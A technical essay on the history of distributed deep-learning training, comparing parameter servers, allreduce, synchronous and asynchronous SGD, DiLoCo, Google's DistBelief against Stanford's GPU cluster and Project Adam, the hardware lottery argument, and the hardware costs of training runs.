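That operation, known as allreduce, starts with a different gradient on each GPU and ends with the sum of all of them on every GPU. A parameter server can do the same job, but if it is a single machine, all the traffic passes through one connection. Iandola, Ashraf and colleagues (2015), in *FireCaffe*, compared it with a reduction tree. In a tree, the GPUs first add their gradients in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until one machine holds the total, which then travels back down the same way. If the gradient occupies W bytes, each connection carries B bytes per second and there are p GPUs, then

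parameter server: time = W × p / B

reduction tree: time = W × 2 log₂(p) / B.

With 128 GPUs, an exchange through the tree takes as long as 14 transfers, compared with 128 for the single server. GoogLeNet, Google's contest entry, has 54 megabytes of parameters. At InfiniBand's 7 gigabytes per second, exchanging them would take about 1 second with the single server and 0.11 seconds with the tree.

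The comparison is somewhat unfair to DistBelief and Project Adam, which spread the parameter server over many machines. Iandola and colleagues acknowledged this and said that the larger such a system gets, the more it resembles a tree.

They tested the method on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with one GPU in each server. Training GoogLeNet on ImageNet-1k took 21 days on one GPU:

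| GPUs | Training time | Speedup | Efficiency | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 days | 1 | 100% | 504 |
| 32 | 23.4 hours | 20 | 63% | 749 |
| 128 | 10.5 hours | 47 | 37% | 1,344 |

All three runs reached 68.3% accuracy, so the speedups compare the time taken to reach the same accuracy. They are evidence against Microsoft's doubts about data parallelism on GPUs. But the paper's full title describes "near-linear acceleration", and the run on 128 GPUs was well short of that. Its efficiency was 37%, so it used 2.7 times as much GPU time as the run on one GPU.

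Much of the success came from choosing GoogLeNet, which was about as accurate as VGG-19, another network of 2014, but had a tenth of the parameters, so its replicas had a tenth as much to send. Iandola and colleagues also increased the mini-batch from 32 images to 1,024, so the replicas needed far fewer exchanges per epoch. Accuracy then depended heavily on the learning rate. Only one of the five rates they tried matched the original accuracy, and the two highest left the network no more accurate than random guessing.

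Another approach was to send less data. A gradient normally uses 32 bits per parameter. In 2014 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reduced this to one bit, which records little more than whether the value is positive or negative. For the network of 250 million parameters, this cuts the time to send a gradient over Ethernet from 8 seconds to a quarter of a second.

The method works because each GPU remembers its rounding error and adds it to the next gradient. Suppose the true gradient for a parameter is 0.6 at every step, and the GPU can send only +1 or −1:

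| Step | Gradient plus earlier error | Sent | Error kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +1 | 0 |

Each value sent was wrong, but together they add up to 3, which is exactly five times 0.6. Iandola and colleagues noted that one-bit gradients lose some accuracy, and used 32-bit gradients in their own system.

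A parameter server could also work well with GPUs if it was designed for them. *GeePS* (2016) describes one that left the GPUs stalled for less than 8% of the time and trained 13 times as fast on 16 machines as on one. With an efficient parameter server designed for CPUs, the GPUs stalled for 65% of the time. Microsoft had therefore been right about the existing software, but wrong to think the problem was inherent in the hardware.

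### The return to synchronous training

DistBelief had trained asynchronously to avoid waiting for slow machines. Faster communication reduced the time lost to waiting, and researchers at Google and elsewhere began to measure how much accuracy asynchronous training lost. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, trained an 18-layer image network with 40 asynchronous workers and counted how many updates reached the parameter server after a worker fetched a parameter and before it returned the gradient. The average was 14.5 for the top layer and 39 for the bottom one. The bottom layer's gradients were more out of date because a worker reads that layer's parameters at the start of the forward pass and finishes its gradients at the end of the backward pass.

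To measure how old gradients affect accuracy, they deliberately used them to train a small network to read handwritten digits. With fresh gradients, the network got 0.36% of the test digits wrong. The error rate rose to 0.47% with gradients 20 steps old on average, and to 0.79% with gradients 50 steps old. Chilimbi and colleagues had found the opposite on the same digits, and believed that the noise from asynchronous training helped their network. The two results could both hold if a little noise helps but a lot does harm.

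Synchronous training avoids stale gradients, but each step has to wait for the slowest worker. Chen and colleagues timed 100 workers and found that the 98th gradient arrived within 2 seconds in 80% of steps, while the last arrived that quickly in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds.

They solved this by using a few more workers than necessary and ignoring the slowest. With 100 machines, they estimated that training would finish soonest if each step used the first 96 gradients to arrive and dropped the other four. Dropping more would have shortened each step but made the gradients noisier, so training would have needed more steps.

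On ImageNet-1k, synchronous training with these backup workers was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training. It was 3 hours slower with 53 workers, but 6 hours faster with 106 and 18 hours faster with 212. Adding workers increased the staleness, so the asynchronous runs needed more updates. This evidence against DistBelief's method is more convincing because it came from Google's own researchers, who used a parameter server for both kinds of training.

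### ImageNet-1k in an hour

With synchronous training, the combined mini-batch grows with the number of GPUs. At 32 images per GPU, 256 GPUs process 8,192 images for each update. Larger mini-batches mean fewer updates per epoch, and earlier attempts to use them had usually lost accuracy. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook showed in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) that this loss was avoidable for mini-batches of up to about 8,000 images. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters.

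Their main rule was to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the mini-batch, as Krizhevsky had done in 2014. The one-parameter network w·x shows why. With w starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.02, two steps on two examples each took w to 1.55, while one step on all four examples took it only to 1.30. Doubling the learning rate to 0.04 takes w to 1.60 in that single step, close to the 1.55 from two steps.

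The rule fails when the gradient changes a lot between small steps, as it does early in training. Goyal and colleagues therefore started with the learning rate for a small mini-batch and raised it gradually over the first five epochs. Their tests show how much each measure mattered:

| Images per mini-batch | Learning rate | Wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Normal | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | Normal, not scaled up | 41.67% |
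| 8,192 | Scaled up from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | Scaled up gradually | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | Scaled up gradually | 24.79% |

Training took one hour on 256 GPUs and 29 hours on eight GPUs in a single server. The larger run used 256 GPU-hours, only about 10% more than the smaller run's 232, so its efficiency was about 90%.

The servers used Ethernet, which Coates and colleagues had ruled out in 2013, but at 50 gigabits per second instead of one. Goyal and colleagues calculated how much of this they needed. The gradient of ResNet-50 occupies 100 megabytes, and an allreduce sends about twice that from each server. The backward pass takes about an eighth of a second, so

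200 megabytes / 0.125 seconds = 1.6 gigabytes per second, or 12.8 gigabits per second.

They estimated the requirement at about 15 gigabits after allowing for overhead. They could spread the traffic over the whole backward pass because the GPU can send one layer's gradient while computing the next.

Their allreduce was also better than FireCaffe's tree. Each server is responsible for one part of the gradient, adds up that part across all the servers, and sends out the result. With p servers, each one sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient, which is always less than twice its size. In effect, every server trains while also acting as one shard of a parameter server.

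The servers can pass the parts around a ring, which takes 2(p − 1) rounds for p servers, or exchange them in pairs, which takes 2 log₂(p). With 32 servers, the ring takes 62 rounds and exchanging in pairs takes 10. Goyal and colleagues found that exchanging in pairs was three times as fast.

A few months later, Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, cut the time to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs of the same model, which is also 256 GPU-hours. The two runs are not exactly comparable, because their network reached 74.9% accuracy and Facebook's reached 76.3%.

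### Loosely synchronised training across data centres

Synchronous training became the standard method for large language models, but it assumes fast connections and machines that rarely fail. Both assumptions become harder to meet when one run spreads over several data centres. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which groups of chips synchronise only occasionally. Each group, or learner, holds a complete copy of the network and trains it alone for H steps. The learners then work out how far each parameter has moved, average these changes, and treat the average as a gradient:

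Δ = average over learners of (parameters H steps ago − parameters now).

The learners apply this gradient, with momentum, to the shared parameters from H steps ago, and all continue from the result. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but it still arrives in bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes the bursts by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronising them at different times, while training continues. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the learners exchange one fragment per step. For a network of 250 million parameters, each fragment is 42 megabytes and takes a third of a second to send over 1-gigabit Ethernet, compared with 8 seconds for all the parameters.

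In both methods, the learners still had to stay synchronised. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Learners send fragments to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken learners. The synchroniser runs on CPUs, and the team named DistBelief's parameter server as its inspiration. Dean (2026), one of the project's advisers, also traced Google's work on asynchronous training back to the DistBelief paper in a post on the day the project was announced.

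The team brought back asynchronous training mainly because of hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, conventional training spent 58% of the available chip time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Eight decoupled learners raised this to 88%. The two methods produced about equally good networks with 5 billion parameters. On text tests, the networks averaged 69.7% with conventional training and 69.8% with the new method. On image tests, the scores were 59.4% and 58.6%.

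Stale and partial updates can still harm training. In a test with chips of different speeds, the team let the synchroniser proceed as soon as one learner had reported. No chip was idle, but the average score on images fell to 25.7%, compared with 37.6% when all eight learners waited for one another. Adding a short wait let more learners contribute to each update and raised the score to 37.0%, still with no chip idle. Chen and colleagues had made a similar compromise, waiting for most of their workers but not for the last few.

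NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth across eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter network across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Dicki (2026), in *Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Redefines Distributed AI Training*, reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation. At two bytes per parameter, sending a single copy of that network at 2 gigabits per second would take 96 seconds, so exchanging full gradients at every step would have been far too slow.

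Other groups are trying to extend these methods to larger networks and slower connections. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) finds that DiLoCo's results improve predictably as network size increases. *DiLoCoX* (2025) is aimed at networks of more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow links. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) examines what training across data centres requires of long-distance optical fibre.

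## How much of the saving came from the GPU

Google needed roughly 1,000 CPU machines and three days to train a billion-parameter network, while Stanford needed about three GPU machines and a similar amount of time. People usually credit GPUs with the whole reduction in hardware, a factor of about 300, which assumes that nothing else changed. The blog Smerity compares the same two runs but credits better techniques as well as better hardware.

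### Whether the two groups did the same job

Stanford's run took "a couple of days", or about 144 machine-hours, compared with 72,000 for the CPU cluster. That is a ratio of about 500 to 1, which is larger than the difference in the number of machines.

The two networks were similar, but their parameter counts are not directly comparable. Google's network had separate weights for encoding and decoding an image, while Stanford's used one set for both. Stanford's 1.8 billion parameters would be 3.6 billion if counted Google's way. Stanford therefore had the larger network, which makes its saving more impressive.

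The training procedures also differed. Le and colleagues trained all three stages of their network at once, with five replicas sending updates asynchronously. Coates and colleagues trained one stage at a time, synchronously, and needed about two passes over the images for each of the later stages. When they also tried tuning all the stages together, the loss fell but the results did not improve, so Google may have used a more elaborate procedure than the task required. Google did not publish how many passes it made.

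### The arithmetic each cluster could do

None of the papers compares the two clusters' total arithmetic, so the estimate here rests on an assumption about Google's processors, which the company did not name. A typical server core of the time ran at 2 to 2.5 gigahertz and could do eight operations per cycle, or 16 to 20 gigaFLOP/s. The whole cluster then had a peak of

16,000 cores × 16 to 20 gigaFLOP/s = 256 to 320 teraFLOP/s.

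Coates and colleagues put each of their GPUs at about 1 teraFLOP/s with well-optimised code, which makes 12 teraFLOP/s for the three servers. Google's cluster could in principle do 21 to 27 times as much arithmetic per second. Because it also ran for a day longer, it could have done 32 to 40 times as much in total.

This comparison favors the CPUs because it uses the theoretical peak of Google's cluster but the practical speed of the GPU cluster. Even so, the theoretical peak of 12 GTX 680 cards was about 37 teraFLOP/s, far below that of Google's cluster. A lack of raw arithmetic speed in CPUs therefore doesn't explain why Google used 1,000 machines.

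### How little of it Google used

Training takes about six operations per parameter per image. With 1 billion parameters and 10 million images, one pass takes

6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Three days is 259,200 seconds, so the utilisation depends on how many passes Google made:

| Passes | Operations | Average speed (teraFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.23 | 0.07–0.09% |
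| 2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.46 | 0.14–0.18% |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 | 0.7–0.9% |
| 550–690 | 3.3–4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 128–160 | 50% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI, lists 6.0 × 10¹⁷ operations for this run, which matches the row for ten passes. At that count, the cluster would have done less than 1% of the arithmetic it could have done. Reaching 50% would have taken more than 500 passes through the images, which is very unlikely.

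The same calculation can be done for a single training step, which processes one mini-batch of 100 images. In one pass over the data, each of the five replicas would have processed 2 million images, or 20,000 mini-batches. Over three days, that is 13 seconds per mini-batch, or 1.3 seconds if there were ten passes. At full speed, the 169 machines in a replica could have done the arithmetic for a mini-batch in 11 to 14 milliseconds.

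Two ordinary losses are enough to bring utilisation below 1%. DistBelief ran 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. By Amdahl's law, this suggests a speedup of about 13 on a replica of 169 machines, an efficiency of 8%. Caffe used between 8% and 18% of the peak performance of the CPUs in one server. If DistBelief's code for a single machine was about as efficient as Caffe's, multiplying the two efficiencies gives a utilisation of between 0.6% and 1.4%.

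Speech recognition also provides some evidence. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding by Seide's group at Microsoft that Downpour SGD on 1,600 cores was not much better than a single GPU for a fully connected network. On the same assumption about cores, those 1,600 cores had a peak of 26 to 32 teraFLOP/s, many times what one GPU of the period delivered. Google's own comparison was more favorable to DistBelief, but its fastest run probably used more cores.

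Stanford did not use its GPUs fully either. Its network used each weight for both encoding and decoding, which took about ten operations per weight for each image. Two passes through the images with 1.8 billion parameters therefore took 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, not counting some work to run images through stages already trained. If this took two days, the 12 GPUs together averaged 2.1 teraFLOP/s, about a sixth of their practical speed.

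According to Epoch AI's figures, training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, almost as many as Google's run. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it in under a week on two gaming GPUs.

### Splitting the factor of 500

The factor of 500 in machine-hours is the product of two smaller ones. The first is how much more arithmetic a GPU server could do than a CPU server. The second covers everything else, including idle time, communication and any difference in the amount of work. The split depends on how one counts the arithmetic:

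| Basis of comparison | GPU server relative to CPU server | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in practice, CPUs at peak | 13–16 | 32–40 |
| Good code on both | 22–28 | 18–22 |
| Theoretical peak of both | 39–48 | 10–13 |

The middle row is the most useful, because it compares what a skilled programmer could get from each machine. It assumes that good training code reaches 56% of a CPU's peak, which Hadjis and colleagues later achieved on one CPU. In that row, the GPUs account for a factor of about 25 and everything else for about 20. Even in the row most favourable to the GPUs, they account for a factor of less than 50.

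The number of passes Google made is uncertain, but this makes little difference here, because the waste belongs in the second column either way. If Google made two passes, its cluster was mostly idle, and if it made ten, the cluster was less idle but did more work than Stanford's.

Some of the savings in the second column were still an indirect benefit of GPUs. Because one GPU server did the arithmetic of many CPU servers, Stanford could fit its network on three machines and avoid most of the delays that come from splitting a network over 169. A defender of the 300-fold figure could reasonably credit those savings to GPUs too. That argument would be weaker if CPU servers could also train a large network without splitting it over so many machines.

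### Project Adam, a test on CPUs alone

Chilimbi and colleagues at Microsoft provided that test in 2014. They kept the CPU servers, the parameter server and the asynchronous training, and redesigned the software around them. Their servers had 16 cores each, the same as Google's. Their network classified ImageNet-22k images with 29.8% accuracy, against Google's 15.8% with pre-training and 13.6% without. It passed 13.6% within a day.

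The table adds a GPU system from the following year, which *Poseidon* (2015) describes:

| System | Machines | Days | Machine-hours | Accuracy on ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistBelief, by Microsoft's account | 2,000 | 7 | 336,000 | 13.6% |
| Project Adam, first day | 62 | 1 | 1,488 | above 13.6% |
| Project Adam, full run | 62 | 10 | 14,880 | 29.8% |
| Poseidon | 8, with one GPU each | 3 | 576 | 23.7% |

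Microsoft's Project Adam used no GPUs, yet at equal accuracy its advantage in machine-hours was at least 226 to 1, close to the well-known ratio of 300. The 23-to-1 figure compares runs that reached different accuracies.

The ratio may be much too high, because Google never confirmed that it used 2,000 machines for a week. *Poseidon* lists Google's ImageNet result at 1,000 machines for three days, which are the published figures for the run on unlabelled data. Those figures would reduce the ratio at equal accuracy to 48.

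### How Project Adam saved time

Much of the gain came from using the CPU's cache instead of its slower main memory. Chilimbi and colleagues divided each network so that the part of a layer a machine was working on fitted in its cache. Adding machines then provided more cores and left each machine a smaller part to hold. The largest network they could train efficiently grew faster than the number of machines, and reached 36 billion connections on 16 machines. DistBelief, by contrast, had become less efficient as it added machines.

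They also wrote the matrix multiplication by hand in assembly language, the lowest-level form of program code. The forward pass reads a layer's weights row by row and the backward pass reads them column by column, so a memory layout that suits one slows the other. Their code repacked the weights to suit each pass.

In Project Adam, each thread on a machine worked on its own image, and all the threads shared one set of weights. They updated the weights without locks, which normally make other threads wait while one changes a shared value. If one thread adds 0.3 to a weight and another subtracts 0.1, the weight ends up 0.2 higher whichever goes first. Occasionally two threads change the same weight at once and one update is lost, or a thread computes its update from an old value. The team found that networks tolerated this noise.

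The third saving was in traffic to the parameter server. In a fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs, the gradient for one image is a table with M × N entries. Each entry is the product of one input neuron's output and one output neuron's error:

gradient for weight (i, j) = error of neuron i × output of neuron j.

A machine can therefore send the two lists, M + N values in total, and the parameter server can multiply them out. For k images, the machine sends k × (M + N) values instead of a summed gradient of M × N. Project Adam's fully connected layers had 3,000 neurons, so 200 images require 1.2 million values between two such layers instead of 9 million. The method also moved arithmetic from the training machines, whose CPUs were busy, to the parameter server, which had spare CPU capacity.

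Microsoft's method reduced only the traffic to the server, which still had to send back the full set of weights. *Poseidon* calculates how many values must be moved for a layer of AlexNet with 4,096 inputs and outputs, using four machines and 256 images per machine. Exchanging full matrices both ways moves 134.2 million values, and Microsoft's method moves 75.5 million. If the machines send the short lists directly to one another and each rebuilds the gradient itself, the total falls to 18.9 million. That advantage disappears in large clusters, because the number of pairs of machines grows with the square of the cluster's size.

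Project Adam also spent less time waiting for slow machines. A thread whose data had not arrived could start on another image. The system ended each epoch once 75% of the replicas had finished, which made training up to 20% faster without reducing accuracy.

A replica occupied only three or four machines. (The paper describes 48 training machines as 16 replicas of four machines each, which would need 64.) So a large image network did not have to be spread over 169 machines to be trained on CPU servers, and the GPU was only part of the reason Stanford's cluster was compact.

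### What else Microsoft changed

Microsoft also changed the network. Google's was locally connected, while Microsoft's had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Convolutional layers have few weights, so they suit a small cache and a slow connection. Toronto's convolutional network had already beaten Google's on the 2009 release of ImageNet, so Microsoft would probably have beaten Google on accuracy even with ordinary software.

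Chilimbi and colleagues tried to rule out the network's size as the reason for the improvement. They trained a smaller version with 1.1 billion connections, about as many as Google's, and it reached 24% accuracy. This shows that size was not the main reason, but it doesn't rule out the difference in design. The smaller version was still convolutional, unlike Google's network, and Microsoft's training images included shifted, reflected and rotated copies.

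Microsoft's researchers gave asynchronous training part of the credit for their lead over Google. Their network scored 99.63% on handwritten digits when trained asynchronously and 99.39% when trained on a single thread. But asynchronous training is a poor explanation for the lead, because Google's DistBelief used it too.

Poseidon's result helps separate the processor's effect from the network's, because its network was convolutional and about the same size as Microsoft's in Project Adam, with 1.8 billion connections. Poseidon used 26 times fewer machine-hours, but it stopped at 23.7% accuracy. Project Adam must have passed that level before its tenth day, so at equal accuracy the GPU's advantage was less than 26-fold. *Poseidon* notes that a completely fair comparison was impossible, since the groups had different hardware, networks and test procedures.

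In *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters*, You, Buluç and Demmel tested the effect of software more cleanly, by comparing two versions of one training method on the same multi-GPU machine. In the original version, a master exchanged weights with one GPU at a time, and communication took 87% of the running time. The new version exchanged weights through a tree, kept more data on the GPUs and overlapped communication with computing. Communication fell to 14% of the running time, and training became 5.3 times as fast. Bad software could evidently waste most of a GPU system's time too, so the idle time in Google's cluster was not peculiar to CPUs.

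### Google's own move away from DistBelief

Google kept training on CPUs after the Stanford result. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the GoogLeNet paper, reports that the team used only a CPU version of DistBelief. It roughly estimates that a "few high-end GPUs" could have trained the network within a week, with memory as the main limit.

The estimate was sound, since a single GPU later took 21 days to train GoogLeNet, and three GPUs at perfect efficiency would have taken a week. The cost of Google's own run remains unknown because, as *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) notes, the company never reported how long its CPU cluster took. The network evidently did not require CPUs, which fits Dean's explanation that Google used the processors it already had.

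By 2015 more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had used DistBelief in products such as Search, Translate and Street View. Google then replaced it with TensorFlow, which could run the same description of a network on a phone, a GPU server or a large cluster. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) presented the change mainly as a gain in flexibility. DistBelief's parameter server was a fixed part of the system. A second paper, also called *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), explained that researchers could now write their own methods for managing shared parameters. TensorFlow could also use Google's new Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks.

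The 2015 paper contains one figure on speed. Training became six times as fast when the team moved Inception, a successor of GoogLeNet, from DistBelief to TensorFlow. The paper does not say whether both versions ran on the same hardware. TensorFlow supported GPUs, so the speedup may have come from better software, from GPUs or from both. The paper left a full evaluation of performance to a later version.

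### CPU clusters with good software

The best evidence of how much the processor itself contributes comes from 2017, when several groups competed to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k fastest. By then the CPU and GPU groups both had good software and used the same synchronous method, so the remaining difference between them was mostly hardware.

You and colleagues used Intel's Skylake server CPUs and its Knights Landing chips, which have about 70 simpler cores and faster memory. They kept a thousand or more chips busy with mini-batches of up to 32,000 images. Goyal and colleagues' scaled-up learning rate no longer preserves accuracy at that size. LARS (Layer-wise Adaptive Rate Scaling) avoids most of the loss by giving each layer its own learning rate. *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (2017) reports similar times on Skylake CPUs, with a faster training schedule:

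| Run | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 256 GPUs | 60 | 256 |
| You and colleagues | 1,024 CPUs | 48 | 819 |
| You and colleagues | 1,600 CPUs | 31 | 827 |
| You and colleagues | 2,048 Knights Landing | 20 | 683 |
| *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* | 512 CPUs | 70 | 597 |
| *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* | 1,024 CPUs | 44 | 751 |

One GPU did the work of about 3.2 CPUs. Facebook put eight GPUs in each server, so one of its servers would do the work of about 13 servers with two CPUs each. The CPU runs reached about 75% accuracy and Facebook's reached 76%, so the comparison slightly favours the CPUs.

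The gap was larger for AlexNet. Yang You and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs in 11 minutes on 1,024 CPUs, or 188 CPU-hours. They report that Nvidia had trained it for 90 epochs in two hours on one DGX-1 server, which has eight GPUs, or 16 GPU-hours. For the same number of epochs, the CPUs took nearly 11 times as many chip-hours. AlexNet has 12.5 times as many parameters to exchange for each unit of arithmetic as ResNet-50, so spreading it over a thousand CPUs loses more time to communication. Here again, the GPU's advantage was partly that it needed fewer machines.

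Ratios of 3 to 11 per chip are large enough for a laboratory to base its purchases on, but they are far below 300. CPU clusters with good software were also now setting speed records that DistBelief could not have come close to.

### The hardware lottery

The comparison between Google and Stanford has become a standard example in arguments about how hardware shapes research. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses it to illustrate how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

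Hooker's main example is the slow acceptance of deep neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but most researchers did not take deep networks seriously until about 2012. Hooker blames this largely on CPUs, which are poorly suited to matrix multiplication because they fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, known as the von Neumann bottleneck. Specialised machines for neural networks appeared in the 1980s and 1990s but never found enough customers to survive. GPUs already had a mass market in video games when researchers began using them for neural networks.

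As a "striking example" of the resulting jump in efficiency, Hooker cites Google's 16,000 CPU cores and says that Stanford solved the same task a year later with "only two CPU cores and four GPUs". The second count is wrong. Coates and colleagues describe servers with two quad-core CPUs and four GPUs each, and they used three of them:

3 servers × 2 CPUs × 4 cores = 24 CPU cores, and 3 servers × 4 GPUs = 12 GPUs.

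Hooker seems to have mistaken two CPUs for two cores and one server for the whole cluster. Correcting this reduces the ratio of CPU cores from 8,000 to 667, but neither ratio means much because GPUs did most of Stanford's arithmetic.

More seriously, the example credits hardware with a saving that owed a lot to software. CPUs did have a memory bottleneck, but Project Adam got around much of it by keeping weights in the cache, and it set the record on ImageNet-22k with a deep convolutional network. Hooker writes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but Project Adam comes close to showing that convolutional networks would have succeeded on CPUs in 2014.

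This is a smaller problem for Hooker's account of the 1980s and 1990s. CPUs then were thousands of times slower than the ones Microsoft used, and better use of the cache would not have closed the gap. Microsoft's team also knew in advance that convolutional networks were worth the effort, because they based their design on AlexNet and a similar network, both trained on GPUs. Cheap GPU computing helped researchers find the idea, and CPUs could then run it too. Hooker's definition also includes software, and part of her essay covers programming languages that favoured other kinds of AI. Google's low utilisation fits her argument about software better than her argument about chips.

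Later writers have extended the argument to current systems. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as generating text by diffusion. A post on Computer Architecture Today makes a similar point and contrasts DistBelief's tens of thousands of CPU cores with AlexNet's two GPUs. This comparison is even less controlled than Hooker's, because the two networks had different designs and tasks.

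The Stanford group's change to Google's design is a better example of a hardware lottery than the machine counts. The group made neurons share windows in blocks only because this ran faster on a GPU, and had no evidence that blocks would help a network to recognise anything. Hooker's own example from recent research is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Stanford could adapt its network to the GPU with a small change, but a design that needs a larger change may never be tested fairly.

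## What the hardware cost: purchase, rent and spare capacity

The billion-parameter run cost either more than a million dollars or about two thousand, depending on which expenses are included. A laboratory that must buy its machines pays far more than a company that uses idle machines it already owns.

### Four prices for one run

The purchase price is the cost of buying every machine the run needs. But the machines can do other work for years afterwards, so charging all of it to one run overstates that run's cost. Amortisation spreads the price over the machines' useful life:

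amortised cost of a run = purchase price × length of run / useful life.

The rental price is what a cloud company charges per hour for equivalent machines. It has to cover the building, electricity and staff, as well as the hours when nobody rents the machines. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the machines during the run. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the opportunity cost is zero, and their owner pays only for the extra electricity.

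Data-centre operators separate capital costs, which a company pays in advance and depreciates over time, from running costs such as electricity, repairs and salaries (Yu, 2017, lecture slides). Moreira and Moreno, at IBM, divide the cost of computing into five parts: the building, its power and cooling equipment, the servers, electricity and server management. The prices newspapers give for a computer system usually cover only the servers.

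### The press figures of June 2013

The Register, crediting *Wired*, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and Stanford's at around $20,000. Google had about 333 times as many machines, but its equipment cost only about 50 times as much because each Stanford server was more expensive, averaging about $6,667 compared with $1,000 for Google's.

The article in The Register also gives the impression that the $20,000 system trained the 11-billion-parameter network. That network needed 16 servers with 64 graphics cards in total. SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb* priced a GTX 680 at more than $400, so the cards alone would have cost over $25,600. The $20,000 must refer to the three-server system, whose 12 cards cost about $4,800, leaving about $15,000 for everything else. At the same price per server, 16 servers would cost about $107,000,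 close to the figure of about $100,000 that also circulated for the larger cluster.

Google's $1,000 per server looks low. James Hamilton, an Amazon engineer who published cost models of large data centres, assumed $1,450 per server in a talk (Hamilton (2011)) and about $2,000 in an earlier paper. His servers were probably smaller than Google's. In the 2011 model, 46,000 servers share 8 megawatts, or 174 watts each, which is little for a server with 16 busy cores. Stanford's servers had only eight CPU cores and cost about $5,000 each without their graphics cards, though that price includes InfiniBand equipment and a university buys in small quantities.

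Google bought servers by the thousand. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, an article by its engineers, says that prices at that volume depend on negotiation and that Google does not let them publish any. The $1 million is probably a round figure at the low end. A cost of $1.5 million to $2 million seems more likely for Google, and an outsider paying Stanford's prices might have needed $5 million.

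### Wear, electricity and rent

Hamilton's 2011 model replaces servers after three years, or 1,095 days. On the press figures, three days of wear cost

Google: $1,000,000 × 3 / 1,095 = $2,740

Stanford: $20,000 × 3 / 1,095 = $55.

The ratio is still 50, but both sums are now small. Stanford's run took only about two days, which lowers its share to $37 and raises the ratio to 75. Google's share would be $5,479 if its servers cost $2,000 each.

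Electricity adds a surprisingly similar amount. For the power a server draws, 174 watts from Hamilton's model is a reasonable lower limit. Jouppi, Young and colleagues, in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), provide an upper one: they measured 455 watts for a busy Google server of 2015 with two 18-core CPUs. Hamilton assumed a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 0.45 kilowatt-hours of cooling and other overhead for each one the servers used. A thousand servers running for 72 hours then cost

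1,000 × 0.174 kW × 72 h × 1.45 × $0.07 = $1,272

at the lower limit, and $3,325 at the upper. Stanford's three servers, at about a kilowatt each, would have used $15 worth in two days.

Servers make up 57% of monthly costs in Hamilton's model, power distribution and cooling equipment 18%, electricity 13%, networking 8% and other infrastructure 4%. At $1,450 per server, three days of wear on 1,000 servers cost $3,973, so the full cost would be about $7,000 ($3,973 / 0.57), or just under 10 cents per machine-hour. Staff would add little, because Hamilton put administration below 10% of costs, and often below 5%, in facilities with tens of thousands of servers.

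Renting was much more expensive. In 2015 Amazon offered one-CPU servers at $0.68 an hour. Two of them would roughly match one of Google's 16-core machines, so the run's 72,000 machine-hours would cost about $98,000. At Amazon's 2012 list price of about $2.40 an hour for a 16-core server, the run would cost about $173,000. Stanford used 12 GPUs for two days, or 576 GPU-hours. At the 2015 price of $0.47 an hour, that would cost about $270, if one rented GPU matched a GTX 680 and the rented servers had a fast enough network.

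| | Google, 1,000 servers for three days | Stanford, 3 servers for two days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, press figures | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 50 |
| Wear over three years | $2,740 | $37 | 75 |
| Electricity | $1,300–3,300 | $15 | 90–230 |
| Rent at 2015 prices | $98,000 | $270 | 360 |

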